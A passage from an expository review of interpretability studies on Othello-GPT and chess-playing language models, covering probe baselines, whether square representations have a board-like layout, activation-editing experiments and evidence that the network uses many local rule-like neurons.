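| Also whether anyone has ever played there, who, and how long ago | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The first baseline matches the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got by guessing the most common state. The third describes the board as it would look if no disc had ever changed colour, so the gap between its score and 100% is due entirely to flips.

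Garg then trained new probes on the original network. The linear black/white probe scored 0.74, which is below the third floor:

(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

A list of who played where predicts the board better than this probe does, without using the network. The linear mine/yours probe scored 0.99, closing 92% of the gap between the list's score and a perfect score. (The rounded figures would give 95%, because rounding matters more when the gap is only 0.19.) Disc placement alone therefore can't explain the mine/yours probe's accuracy, and the activations must contain most of the effect of the flips.

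A negative share means that this way of reading the activations gives no evidence that the network has the information. The mine/yours probe does find it in the same network. Part of the shortfall arises because Garg's best floor predictor was nonlinear. A linear predictor given the same information as Garg's reaches 0.76, which changes the share from −30% to −7%.

Garg also gave a linear probe the placement facts and the activations together. Adding the activations barely changed accuracy for black/white labels (76.8% to 76.7%), but raised it from 80.8% to 98.9% for mine/yours labels.

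In Garg's analysis, the nonlinear black/white probe scores a surprisingly low 0.89, which covers only 45% of the headroom above the floor. This seems to be mainly because Garg's probes were trained on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the earlier studies. By the same formula, Nanda and colleagues' 98.7% covers about 93% of the headroom. Li and colleagues' best linear probe, at 79.6%, is right at the floor.

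The result also depends on what the simple description contains. Against the first floor, the linear black/white probe recovers 33% of the headroom instead of a negative share. Garg notes that a predictor that guessed flips by rule of thumb would set a higher floor than any of these three, making every probe look less impressive. This matters for very small models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that even an Othello network with one layer and one attention head contains linearly encoded information about the board. Since disc placement alone gives 0.80, it would be useful to know how much of that information concerns flips.

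### Chess

Othello-GPT was trained on random games, and the same techniques had worked poorly on the version trained on human games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the human dataset had been too small, and turned to chess, where billions of games are available online. Karvonen trained two networks on 16 million games. The networks read the record of a game one character at a time, as in "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predict the next character. They don't receive a separate token for each square, so they have to learn that "e" followed by "4" names one.

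The larger network, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't replaying games from memory. Karvonen's linear probes classified each square as one of 13 states: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. They classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained network.

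Accuracy per square slightly overstates how well the probes decode the whole board. At 99.6%, they get about one square wrong in every four positions. If the errors were independent, they would get the entire board right in about 77% of positions (0.996⁶⁴). The same calculation applies to the 99.6% for Othello.

Karvonen followed Nanda and colleagues in labelling pieces "mine" and "yours", but the experiment doesn't test whether these labels work better than "white" and "black". It uses separate sets of probes for white's moves and black's. In the set for white's moves, "mine" always means white, so those probes would have scored the same with the labels "white" and "black".

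Later work suggests that linear probes can read absolute colours from chess networks. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models on various datasets and labelled the pieces white or black regardless of whose turn it was. For the 12 models trained only on moves, linear probes classified 82% to 97% of squares correctly. Chess may differ from Othello here because chess pieces keep their colour for the whole game and white and black pawns move in opposite directions, whereas Othello discs change sides and the rules treat both players alike.

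However, these averages hide the probes' tendency to predict "empty", which is usually correct late in the game, when most squares are empty. Balogh and Jelasity therefore also scored the probes on only the squares that held a piece or were predicted to hold one.

| Training data | All squares | Squares with a real or predicted piece |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 82% | 56% |
| 16 million human games | 97% | 93% |

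These are the weakest and the strongest of the 12 models. The gap shrinks with more training data, but even the best probe is less reliable at identifying pieces than its headline figure suggests.

The other 12 models learned both to predict moves and to report the board. Their probes scored 98% to 100%, but the models made legal moves hardly more often. Balogh and Jelasity also found only a weak causal link between the decoded board and the predictions. So even when a probe can read the board almost perfectly, the board may have little effect on what the model predicts.

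*Chess-World-Model* (2026) makes tracking the board the training task itself and provides 10 million games for comparing different kinds of network. Success would show that a network can learn to track a board when trained to do so. Othello-GPT and Karvonen's networks are more surprising because they learned to do it without being trained to. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* has since proposed an algorithm by which a network of this kind works out the position.

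### Why a decoded board is not yet a map

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines its hypothesis as the claim that models trained on Othello moves can acquire a relevant world model, "including the Othello board layout". The probes give strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the state of every square, but no evidence about the layout.

Researchers train the probe for D3 without any information about where D3 is or which squares surround it. If someone replaced the names of the 64 squares with 64 random words, every probe would end up with the same weights and score. A board appears only when the researchers arrange the 64 outputs in an 8 by 8 grid. Karvonen, for example, shows a picture of the black king's position, as read from the chess network, with a blur of probability around the right squares. The blur comes from the network, but the researcher decided which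 squares to draw next to each other.

Beckmann and Queloz take the success of linear probes as a sign that the network organises the board in a format people can understand. That is fair if they mean that each square's state is easy to read. But linear probes could read the 3 by 3 board with arbitrary labels, Code A, just as easily as the one with coordinates.

Card games provide a control because they have no spatial layout to represent. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on records of more than two million simulated hands of Texas Hold'em poker. They trained probes to identify the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. Linear probes were right about 80% of the time and nonlinear ones about 98%, much like the first results for Othello. A nonlinear probe also estimated a player's chance of winning, and its estimates had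 a correlation of 0.59 with the values from simulations.

These results are weaker evidence than the Othello results that the network has computed a model of the game. The rank of a hand follows from the visible cards, and a small nonlinear probe that can read the cards could itself detect that two of them match. Kamel and colleagues found the information most strongly in the earliest layers, where the network has done the least computation, whereas in Othello-GPT accuracy rises from layer to layer. They don't compare the probes with an untrained network or with predictions from the cards alone, so it's unclear how far the probes could have exceeded those baselines. This hardly matters for the question of format, because the same kind of probe can read both an Othello board and a hand of cards, so its success on Othello can't be a sign of spatial format.

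Karvonen's chess networks provide a second control, this time with an untrained network as a baseline. Karvonen trained a linear probe to tell whether the white player's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, was below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the trained network and 69.3% on the untrained one. A player's rating has no location on the board, yet a linear probe can read it from the same network that encodes the positions of the pieces.

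## Whether the squares are laid out like a board inside the model

A probe can recover what is on every square without showing how the codes for different squares relate to one another. In 1970, in research on how people remember shapes, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman gave the name "second-order isomorphism" to a match between the relations among inner states and the relations among the things they represent. They argued that the inner state for a square has to be closer to the one for a rectangle than to the one for, say, the taste of a fruit, but does not itself have to be square. In their experiment, people judged how similar US states are in shape, first from the names alone and then from outlines, and the two sets of judgements largely agreed.

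The codes can match the board's layout to different degrees. In the weakest case, each square just has its own code, which is enough for a probe to work. The match is closer if the codes most similar to D3's belong to the squares around D3. If the distances between all the codes also follow the same order as the distances between the squares, someone could draw the board from the codes alone, though not determine its size or orientation.

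A model can also arrange its codes neatly for things that have no location. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned to multiply, in which the codes for the ten digits form a pentagonal prism. The prism separates even digits from odd ones and reflects each digit's remainder after division by 5. So a neat arrangement counts as spatial only if it matches the relations between places.

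### An early picture of the board

The directions for the squares in Othello-GPT could have been scattered at random, so Beckmann and Queloz think it matters whether they are arranged like a board. They use this "argument from isomorphism" against a sceptic who compares Othello-GPT to a climate model. Jet streams arise in a climate model, and a well-informed classifier could find them, but the model has no variable for a jet stream and we wouldn't say that it understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the directions for the squares form an orderly layout, which one wouldn't expect if the board were only a by-product of tangled activations.

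The earliest evidence is a plot in the appendix to the first Othello-GPT paper. Li and colleagues treated the weights of each square's probe as a point in 512-dimensional space. They used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular axes along which a set of points varies most, and plotted the points on the first three. When they joined the points for neighbouring squares with lines, the result looked like a bent version of the board's grid. Beckmann and Queloz repeated the analysis in two dimensions with the more accurate mine/yours probes and got a clearer grid, with rows and columns in roughly straight lines.

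However, Li and colleagues also plotted probes trained on a network with random weights, and these produced "a somewhat jumbled version of the board's grid". They describe the trained network's grid as only somewhat clearer.

An untrained network can produce a grid because its activations still contain a scrambled record of the moves. Moves close to D3 affect whether D3 is occupied and by whom, so a probe for D3 does better if it gives those moves some weight. A probe for D4 gives weight to many of the same moves, so the two probes end up similar. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the shape may reflect correlations between neighbouring squares. Beckmann and Queloz accept that the probing method may cause part of the pattern, and add that they did not test whether the network relies on the layout.

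Pictures like these can also mislead because they reduce hundreds of dimensions to two or three. Cao and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of probe directions for legal and illegal moves and checked how well it preserved the order of the angles between them. It scored 0.504, while maps of data without any structure averaged 0.574. They advise using their map only to see which groups of directions separate. To find out whether Othello-GPT's squares have a board-like layout, we need a numerical measure and a baseline to compare it with.

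### Separating the squares from the colours

Lee and colleagues supply both. An ordinary set of probes learns 192 directions independently, so it contains no record that "D3 is mine" and "D3 is empty" concern the same square. Their alternative uses the tensor product, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 as a way for a neural network to hold structured information. It assigns one vector to each role, here a square, and one to each filler, here "mine", "yours" or "empty". (Lee and colleagues call these three labels colours.) To record that a square has a certain colour, one multiplies every number in the square's vector by every number in the colour's vector, which gives a small table. The sum of these tables over all 64 squares describes the whole board:

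B = Σ r_s f_y(s)ᵀ

Here r_s is the vector for square s, and f_y(s) is the vector for the colour on that square.

The probe has to learn the square vectors, the colour vectors and a linear map that turns the network's 512 activations into the table B. It then gives each combination of square s and colour c the score

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

and predicts the colour with the highest score. During training, the probe receives the correct contents of the squares but no information about which squares are next to each other.

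Suppose a board has only two squares, D3 and D4, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let "mine" be (1, 1), "yours" (1, −1) and "empty" (−1, 0), so that the first number separates occupied from empty and the second gives the owner. If D3 is mine and D4 is yours, the table B has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying D3's vector by B gives the first row, whose dot products with "mine", "yours" and "empty" are 2, 0 and −1. The highest score is for "mine", so the probe outputs "mine".

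The square vectors don't have to be perpendicular. If we change D4 to (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with D3, the rows of B become (1.6, 0.4) and (0.8, −0.8). D3 now scores 2.0 for "mine" and 1.2 for "yours", so the answer is still right, but by a smaller margin. When 64 squares are represented in fewer than 64 dimensions, some of their vectors must overlap, and the pattern of overlaps can give the squares a layout.

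Lee and colleagues found that 52 numbers per square and two per colour were enough for 99% accuracy, about the same as ordinary linear probes. The learned colour vectors had the same arrangement as in the example, with one axis for empty or occupied and another for the owner. Their whole probe has 56,582 adjustable numbers, while the ordinary probes have 98,304 in total. When they compressed the ordinary probes to the same size without separating squares from colours, accuracy fell to 85%, so the separation captures a real regularity in the 192 directions.

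They also used the probe to edit the network's representation of the board. To turn a disc on D3 from "yours" to "mine", they replaced one product with the other in B, converted the difference back into a change in the 512 activations, and added that change at every layer. On 1,000 test positions, the edited network's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board with almost no errors, even after edits to several squares at once. They tried ten strengths for each edit, which makes success easier than using one fixed strength.

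Edits with ordinary linear probes worked about as well, so these experiments confirm that the directions affect the network's output but don't favour the tensor product over a plain list of directions. They also don't test the layout, because changing what is on D3 doesn't show whether the network uses the similarity between its codes for D3 and D4.

### How much of the layout comes from the network

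Lee and colleagues measured the layout in two ways. First, they matched each square with the squares whose vectors were most similar to its own, choosing as many as it has neighbours on the board: three for a corner, five for an edge square and eight for the rest. About 60% of these matches were true neighbours, compared with the 11% expected from picking squares at random.

For the second measurement, they took all 2,016 pairs of squares and sorted them by how many rows and columns apart they are. They used the average similarity in each group as a prediction for every pair in it, and calculated how much of the variation these predictions explain:

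R² = 1 − Σ(similarity − group average)² / Σ(similarity − overall average)²

They did the same for two more probes, which show how much layout could arise without Othello-GPT. Both were 99% accurate on their own data.

| What the probe learned to read | Possible sources of a layout | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | The network, the statistics of real positions, the probe's design | 0.54 |
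| Real positions, with a random vector for each combination of square and colour | The statistics of real positions, the probe's design | 0.24 |
| Invented positions, with an independent random colour on every square | The probe's design | 0.03 |

The last value is about what we would expect with no layout. Averaging the similarities within each of the 63 groups of pairs would explain about 3% of the variation (62/2015) even if the similarities were random.

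The probe in the middle row reads a network much like the scattered one that Beckmann and Queloz imagined, since the codes for D3 and D4 are unrelated random vectors. Its R² is still 0.24. On real boards, nearby discs tend to flip together, and a probe with too few dimensions probably gives their squares overlapping vectors. The same method would therefore find a weak board layout even if Othello-GPT had none. Only the rise from 0.24 to 0.54 needs to be explained by the network's activations.

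A perfect map can score less than 1, though, so 0.54 does not mean "54% spatial". Suppose the code for each square were simply its position measured from the centre of the board. D4 and E4 would be (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which are perpendicular, so their similarity would be 0. D8 and E8, also one column apart, would be (−0.5, 3.5) and (0.5, 3.5), with a similarity of 0.96. The group average would predict both pairs poorly.

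Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself represents the board as a tensor product, or that it has separate subspaces for squares and colours. One reason for caution is that the separation into parts isn't unique. Stretching or tilting all the square vectors, and adjusting the linear map to compensate, would leave every score unchanged. Cao and colleagues encountered this when they trained such probes, measuring an angle between colour vectors of 131° in one training run and 104° in another, with the same accuracy.

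A second version of the probe gives every row and every column its own vector, and represents a square by multiplying its row vector by its column vector. When each vector had eight numbers, the eight row vectors came out almost perpendicular to each other, so row 1 was no closer to row 2 than to row 8. The same was true of the columns. Any two squares therefore had almost perpendicular codes, as in Code A for the 3 by 3 board, even though this probe read the same network as the first.

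In that case the network still has the layout, but the probe's vectors no longer show it, and whatever structure the activations have must now be in the linear map. The directions in the 512-dimensional activation space stay nearly the same in every version and closely match those of independently trained linear probes. A better test would therefore calculate R² for these directions, with the same two baselines. That would combine the numbers from Lee and colleagues with the directions that Beckmann and Queloz plotted. For now, the gap between 0.54 and 0.24 is still good evidence, since the compressed probes had the same freedom in both cases.

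The model probably has no second copy of the board with a different layout. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes removing a square's probe directions from the activations and training a new linear probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three labels.

### Symbolic structure with spatial parts

Smolensky devised tensor product representations to show that neural networks could carry the kind of structure found in symbolic programs, where any variable can take any value. "D3 is mine" has this form, with D3 as the variable and "mine" as the value. On the face of it, a successful tensor product probe seems to favour the symbolic substitute, which makes it a slightly odd tool for finding a board's layout.

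But the scheme does not fix how similar the vectors for different roles are. If they were all perpendicular, they would be arbitrary labels for the squares, as in Code A. They would form a map if closer squares had more similar vectors, and the rule for combining squares with colours would work the same way in both cases. A symbolic substitute, as defined here, needs both arbitrary labels and parts that combine by a rule. Othello-GPT's activations appear to allow parts that combine by a rule without arbitrary labels.

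Ordinary square names combine symbolic and spatial formats. "D3" is a symbol that joins a letter and a number by a fixed rule, but the letters and numbers run in the same order as the columns and rows. Anyone who knows the alphabet can tell from the names alone that D3 is closer to E3 than to H3. A model's format can likewise be symbolic in one respect and spatial in another, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the other.

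### Distance or lines of play

The geometry might still have less to do with distance than it seems. The training games contain no measurements of the board, so Othello-GPT can learn its layout only from which moves are legal. A move is legal only if it traps opposing discs along a row, column or diagonal. Perhaps two squares have similar codes because they share a line, which nearby squares do more often than distant ones.

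The neighbour test can't rule this out, because every neighbour of a square also shares a row, column or diagonal with it. The mistakes are more informative. Lee and colleagues report that most of the non-neighbours retrieved for a square shared a row, column or diagonal with it, compared with only 29% of all non-neighbouring pairs. This fits the rule-lines reading, but a code based on distance would also produce some of this pattern, because the closest squares after the neighbours are two steps away in a straight line.

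R² is no help either. It rewards any consistent dependence on the row and column gaps, and would be just as high if similarity increased with distance. What would separate the two readings is a comparison between pairs of squares that are about equally far apart, only some of which share a line:

| Pair | Distance | Common line? |
|---|---|---|
| D4 and D6 | 2.00 | Yes |
| D4 and E6 | 2.24 | No |
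| D4 and F6 | 2.83 | Yes |
| A1 and A6 | 5.00 | Yes |
| A1 and D5 | 5.00 | No |

If similarity depends on distance alone, D4's code should be more similar to that of E6, a knight's move away, than to that of F6, which is further away but on the same diagonal. A1's code should be about equally similar to those of A6 and D5, which are the same distance from it. If similarity depends on lines, D4's code should be more similar to F6's than to E6's, and A1's should be more similar to that of A6, in the same column, than to D5's. One would average over all pairs with the same row and column gaps and subtract the corresponding averages for the random-vector baseline. The subtraction matters because discs on the same line often flip together, which can create a line pattern without any contribution from the network.

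This shouldn't require a new experiment, since Lee and colleagues have already averaged the similarities for every combination of gaps. They say the higher values belong to nearby squares on the same row, column or diagonal. That suggests both lines and distance matter, but we can't tell from it how much each contributes.

Changing the rules would be a stronger test. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) built a set of Othello-like games and trained networks the same size as Othello-GPT on them. In one variant, a move is legal if it is next to any of the player's own discs, and trapped discs disappear instead of flipping. Researchers could similarly train a network on a game in which discs trap others only along rows and columns. If the codes follow the lines of play, pairs on a diagonal should lose their advantage over pairs a knight's move apart.

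If lines turned out to explain everything, the format would still be spatial in a sense, because order along a line is a relation between places. It would be more like the graphs of linked places that some researchers attribute to human navigators than like a map with coordinates. The squares would be neither laid out as a smooth board inside the network nor stored as 64 arbitrary labels.

### Comparing one network's layout with another's

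Second-order isomorphism can also hold between two sets of codes inside the same network. Chawla and colleagues trained one network on a mix of ordinary Othello games and games with the same rules but scrambled square names. They trained a set of probes for each naming scheme and compared the two sets' directions for the same square and state.

Individual directions in the two sets had an average similarity of 0.03, the same as for random directions. But after Chawla and colleagues applied a single rotation to one whole set, the similarity rose to 0.98. A rotation preserves all the angles within a set, so the relations among the codes must have been almost the same under both naming schemes. When the researchers rotated the network's activations partway through an ordinary game, it predicted the corresponding moves under the scrambled names almost perfectly.

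This supports the argument that which number stands for which square can make no difference to the network. It doesn't show that the shared arrangement looks like a board, because any two sets of perpendicular directions also line up perfectly after a suitable rotation. Rotations in 512 dimensions have so much freedom that even shuffled sets of probe directions reached 0.68, so a high score after alignment means little without a baseline.

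That is a problem for the strongest claim about layout in this literature, which comes from *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello moves: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, fewer than 0.1% of each model's top predictions were illegal. The paper reports up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding" and presents the results as a counterexample to Harnad's symbol grounding problem and to Bender and Koller's argument about text.

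One of the study's two kinds of evidence is a projection of the models' move codes onto a board. For a given position, Yuan and Søgaard marked the square that was a model's most likely next move and the three squares whose codes were closest to that square's code. In their examples from the two best models, the closest code belonged to an adjacent square. They conclude that the models capture the spatial relationships between squares. That may well be right, but they rely on individual positions and don't report how often the pattern holds across the whole board. The codes for neighbouring squares could also be similar because those squares tend to be legal moves in similar positions.

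They also note in passing that Bart often went wrong by predicting adjacent squares, particularly after training on fewer games. This may be just as telling, because a model that represents nearby squares similarly would be more likely to confuse them than one that gives squares arbitrary labels. Still, legal moves cluster around the discs already on the board, so these errors could also come from tracking only roughly where play is happening.

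The grounding claim rests on the other kind of evidence, alignment between models. Yuan and Søgaard ran the same games through two models and looked for a linear map from one model's last-layer activations to the other's. The supervised version used pairs of activations from the same point in the same game, while the unsupervised version had no such pairs. Instead, it trained a second network to classify which model an activation came from, and adjusted the map until the two models' activations were hard to tell apart. A further step refined the map using the best-matching pairs. The score is the average similarity of the activations after alignment.

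The detailed results are weaker than the headline. Unsupervised scores range from 72.6% to 97.2%, with no comparison to untrained models or shuffled games. The models compared had each learned from only 20,000 games. After that much training on random games, 27% to 38% of their top predictions were illegal, so the aligned activations came from models that had not yet mastered the rules. Bart and Mistral had the highest score, 97.2%, without paired examples, but scored only 79.1% with them. It is hard to see why withholding the correct pairs would raise the score if it measured how well matching positions line up.

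More importantly, the alignment method matched one model's activations to the other's, and both models had learned from lists of move names. At best, this shows that different models develop similar internal structure when they learn the same game. It doesn't connect either model's states to squares on a physical or pictured board. In Harnad's example, this would be like finding that two Chinese–Chinese dictionaries have the same pattern of cross-references. Someone who knew no Chinese could use the pattern to match up their entries but still wouldn't know what any of them meant.

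An experiment could compare a model with a real board, for instance by aligning its activations with those of a network trained only on photographs of Othello positions. Success without paired examples would show that the structure of the game is enough to find the right correspondence, up to the four symmetries that are indistinguishable under random play. Harnad could still object that the researchers had chosen what to align the model with, since the same activations would fit the 64 councillors equally well.

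## Whether the model uses one board or many local rules

A probe can read information that has no effect on a network's output. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained a network on a version of Othello in which trapped discs keep their colour. Every game then fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so each square can hold only one colour. Linear probes read the board perfectly from both this network and an untrained one, because a list of the occupied squares already gives the colours. Editing the activations to change a disc's colour barely changed the predicted moves. The network can find the legal moves without representing colour separately from the square.

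*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) describes a similar case in ordinary Othello. A one-layer network made legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read most of the board from it, but editing that board did not steer the network's predictions. The board that probes read from Othello-GPT could therefore also be a by-product.

### Changing one disc

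In the game that opens "D3, E3", black is to move and white owns E4, so a probe reads E4 as "yours". To turn it into "mine", we take the probe's 512 weights for "E4 is mine" and add a multiple of them to the activations at the latest move:

x′ = x + α · w

Here α is the strength of the push. We then compare the network's highest-scoring moves with the moves that would be legal if E4 were black.

| Is the move legal for black? | E2 | E6 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 |
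|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real board | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Board with E4 changed to black | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

F4 was legal only because it trapped E4 against D4. E2 and E6 become legal because they now trap E3 and E5 against E4.

Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations in this way at every layer, in 1,000 test positions. Li and colleagues had used a more laborious gradient method, which adjusts the activations in small steps until a nonlinear probe gives the desired reading, then repeats this at each later layer. Both teams took the network's top N moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing.

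| Average errors per position | No edit | Gradient method | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Li and colleagues, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 | not tested |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 | not tested |

Every wrong move counts twice, since it also pushes a legal move out of the top N. An average of 0.10 therefore means about one wrong move in 20 positions.

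The unreachable boards are the harder test because the network could not have memorised replies to positions that no training game could contain. The board in the example is unreachable because each player always has exactly three discs after two moves, and here black has four. The edits still worked at least as well on unreachable boards as on ordinary ones.

Li and colleagues also used their edits to find which squares a prediction depends on. They changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the top move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. For the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play.

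### The layers where an edit works

Li and colleagues expected an edit at a single layer to have little effect, because later layers also draw on the unedited activations of earlier moves. In one of their examples, they flipped the disc on C4 and the next layer flipped it back. It stayed flipped only after they repeated the edit. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li and colleagues suggest that several layers build the board while using it, so controlling it may take edits at more than one layer.

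A single edit can work if it is made at the right layer, though. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) changed two discs with one edit at layer 4, and the predicted moves matched the edited board almost perfectly.

Baldwin then replaced the whole board by running a linear probe backwards, which turns a desired reading for all 64 squares into a list of 512 numbers, and overwriting the activations at the latest move with that list. This deletes anything else the layer had stored there, but the network still separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. In about 28,000 tests with boards taken from other games, replacement at layers 4 and 5 worked best. When the board was replaced at earlier layers, it mostly reverted to the real one. Replacement at later layers worked less well because it erased results that the network had already worked out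 from the board.

Brodjian and colleagues found the same peak in newly trained networks, and their single-layer edits failed from layer 6 on. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits had no effect in the last two layers, although their probes were close to their most accurate there. The network has apparently finished using the board by then, even though the board can still be read from the activations, so edits may not work at the layer where a probe is most accurate.

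Brodjian and colleagues also varied the rules while keeping the network and training the same. Their edit index is −1 if the network's prediction still matches the original board and +1 if it matches the edited one. Probe skill is the share of a simple guesser's errors that the probe avoids.

| Rules of the game | Probe skill | Edit index |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.98 | +0.82 |
| Play next to one's own disc; trapped discs flip | 0.95 | +0.35 |
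| Play next to one's own disc; no flips | 0.99 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement; no flips | 1.00 | −0.95 |

These values are for edits along a linear probe's directions. Probe skill hardly changes from row to row, while the edit index falls from near the top of its range to near the bottom. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that when the rules are complicated, few methods of predicting moves are simpler for a network than tracking the board.

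The third row shows why a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. The legal moves in that game depend on the colours of the discs, so the network must be tracking colour somehow. The edit failed because the probe directions were the wrong tool for changing it. Brodjian and colleagues eventually edited colour with a separate network that translates a whole board into activations, and the edit index was +0.86. This worked only when they trained the translator on a single point in the game.

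### Moves before the board

If Othello-GPT always computed the board before the moves, the full board should appear in an earlier layer than the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by finding the first layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right, and the first at which the network's top N moves were all legal. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared first, and more often towards the end of the game. This still happened when the researchers required only 90% of the board, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal.

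A shortcut would explain this. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so an empty square surrounded by enemy discs is probably legal, even if the network represents a distant disc incorrectly. The probes also become less accurate at this stage. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network stops computing a perfect board because it has a shortcut, or learned the shortcut because the board is difficult to compute.

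However, the network still uses the board after move 30. When Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 positions from that part of the game, the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11, a 94% drop, compared with 96% in the main test. They suggest that Othello-GPT has several circuits that do the same job, or that it makes a rough prediction in early layers and later refines it using the board.

Hazineh and colleagues found that edits have less effect late in the game, and suspected that the network then relies on surface statistics. They edited one layer at a time and compared the overall pattern of scores, whereas Nanda and colleagues edited every layer and counted wrong moves. That probably accounts for much of the difference in their results, because an edit repeated at every layer is more likely to reach whichever circuit determines the network's output.

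### A bag of heuristics

The evidence so far doesn't show how the model computes the board or what it does with the board afterwards. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) examines both by looking at individual neurons, the units that make up the second step of each layer. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations and, when the result is high enough, adds its own fixed pattern to them.

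A working note behind their analysis, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one rule in detail. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is right if the move trapped B4 and C4 against a disc on D4, but wrong if it trapped discs in some other direction instead. Later layers usually correct the mistake, but the network takes longer to settle on the right colours.

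Lin and colleagues found a second kind of rule in the layers that choose moves. For instance, a move on A1 is legal if B1 and C1 hold enemy discs and D1 holds one of the player's own. They counted 1,036 such patterns on the board and looked for neurons that fire only when a pattern is present. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons did this almost perfectly for patterns that make one particular move legal. Those in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns, or 90.6% under a looser standard.

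The true coverage may be higher still. The figure of 1,036 matches the number of patterns for all 64 squares, including 76 for moves on the four centre squares, where nobody can play. Without those 76, the total is 960 and the two shares rise to about 81% and 98%.

These neurons cover the patterns, but they don't necessarily produce the moves alone. When Lin and colleagues switched off pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by only 1.5% on average. Switching them off in the last layer raised it by 15%, so the neurons there suppress legal moves. Lin and colleagues think these neurons help to even out the probabilities, since every legal move was equally likely in the training games. They also found neurons that respond mainly to the move number, which helps the model rule out moves that are impossible early in the game, such as corners.

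Their best guess is that Othello-GPT has learned many independent rules rather than a compact algorithm, although they could not rule out that it has learned both. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) reports some evidence against this view. Maar tested a theory of how neurons compute which discs flip and found that it was wrong. The process may be more spread out than a rule such as the one for A4 suggests.

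### Finding the rules automatically

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) replaced the manual search with decision trees. A decision tree predicts a value from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, here up to four, such as whether D1 is "yours" and whether E2 is "mine". They trained one tree for each neuron on positions from 6,000 games. The questions could cover the contents of any square, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. Paths that end in high values give a readable rule for when the neuron fires.

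In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 (about 45%) of the 2,048 neurons. The other neurons may follow longer rules or may not be rule-like at all.

The researchers then replaced the well-explained neurons across whole layers with their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons instead, accuracy dropped sharply, especially when the neurons were in layers 5 and 6. This is stronger evidence than the small effects Lin and colleagues found, because removing many neurons at once leaves fewer others to compensate.

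A finer experiment tested whether the rules are separate. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They removed the neurons for one pattern, then measured the move's probability in positions where that pattern made it legal and in positions where the other pattern did.

| For the 48 squares outside the central 4 by 4 block | Removed pattern makes the move legal | Other pattern makes the move legal |
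|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Cases where it fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases where it fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |

So the network checks different lines with partly different neurons. But in about two thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability after its neurons were removed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms that their trees don't capture.

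### When the network breaks a rule

A network made of imperfect rules should sometimes make illegal moves. Cao and colleagues had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games by drawing each move at random according to the network's probabilities, and 11.5% of the games contained an illegal move by move 59. That is roughly one illegal move in 500, or 0.2%, compared with 0.01% for the network's top predictions. The rate is higher because random draws sometimes pick an unlikely move.

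The researchers also added illegal moves to real games and trained linear probes on the activations at those moves. One probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another, which also identified the broken rule, was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for random guessing among its four possible answers.

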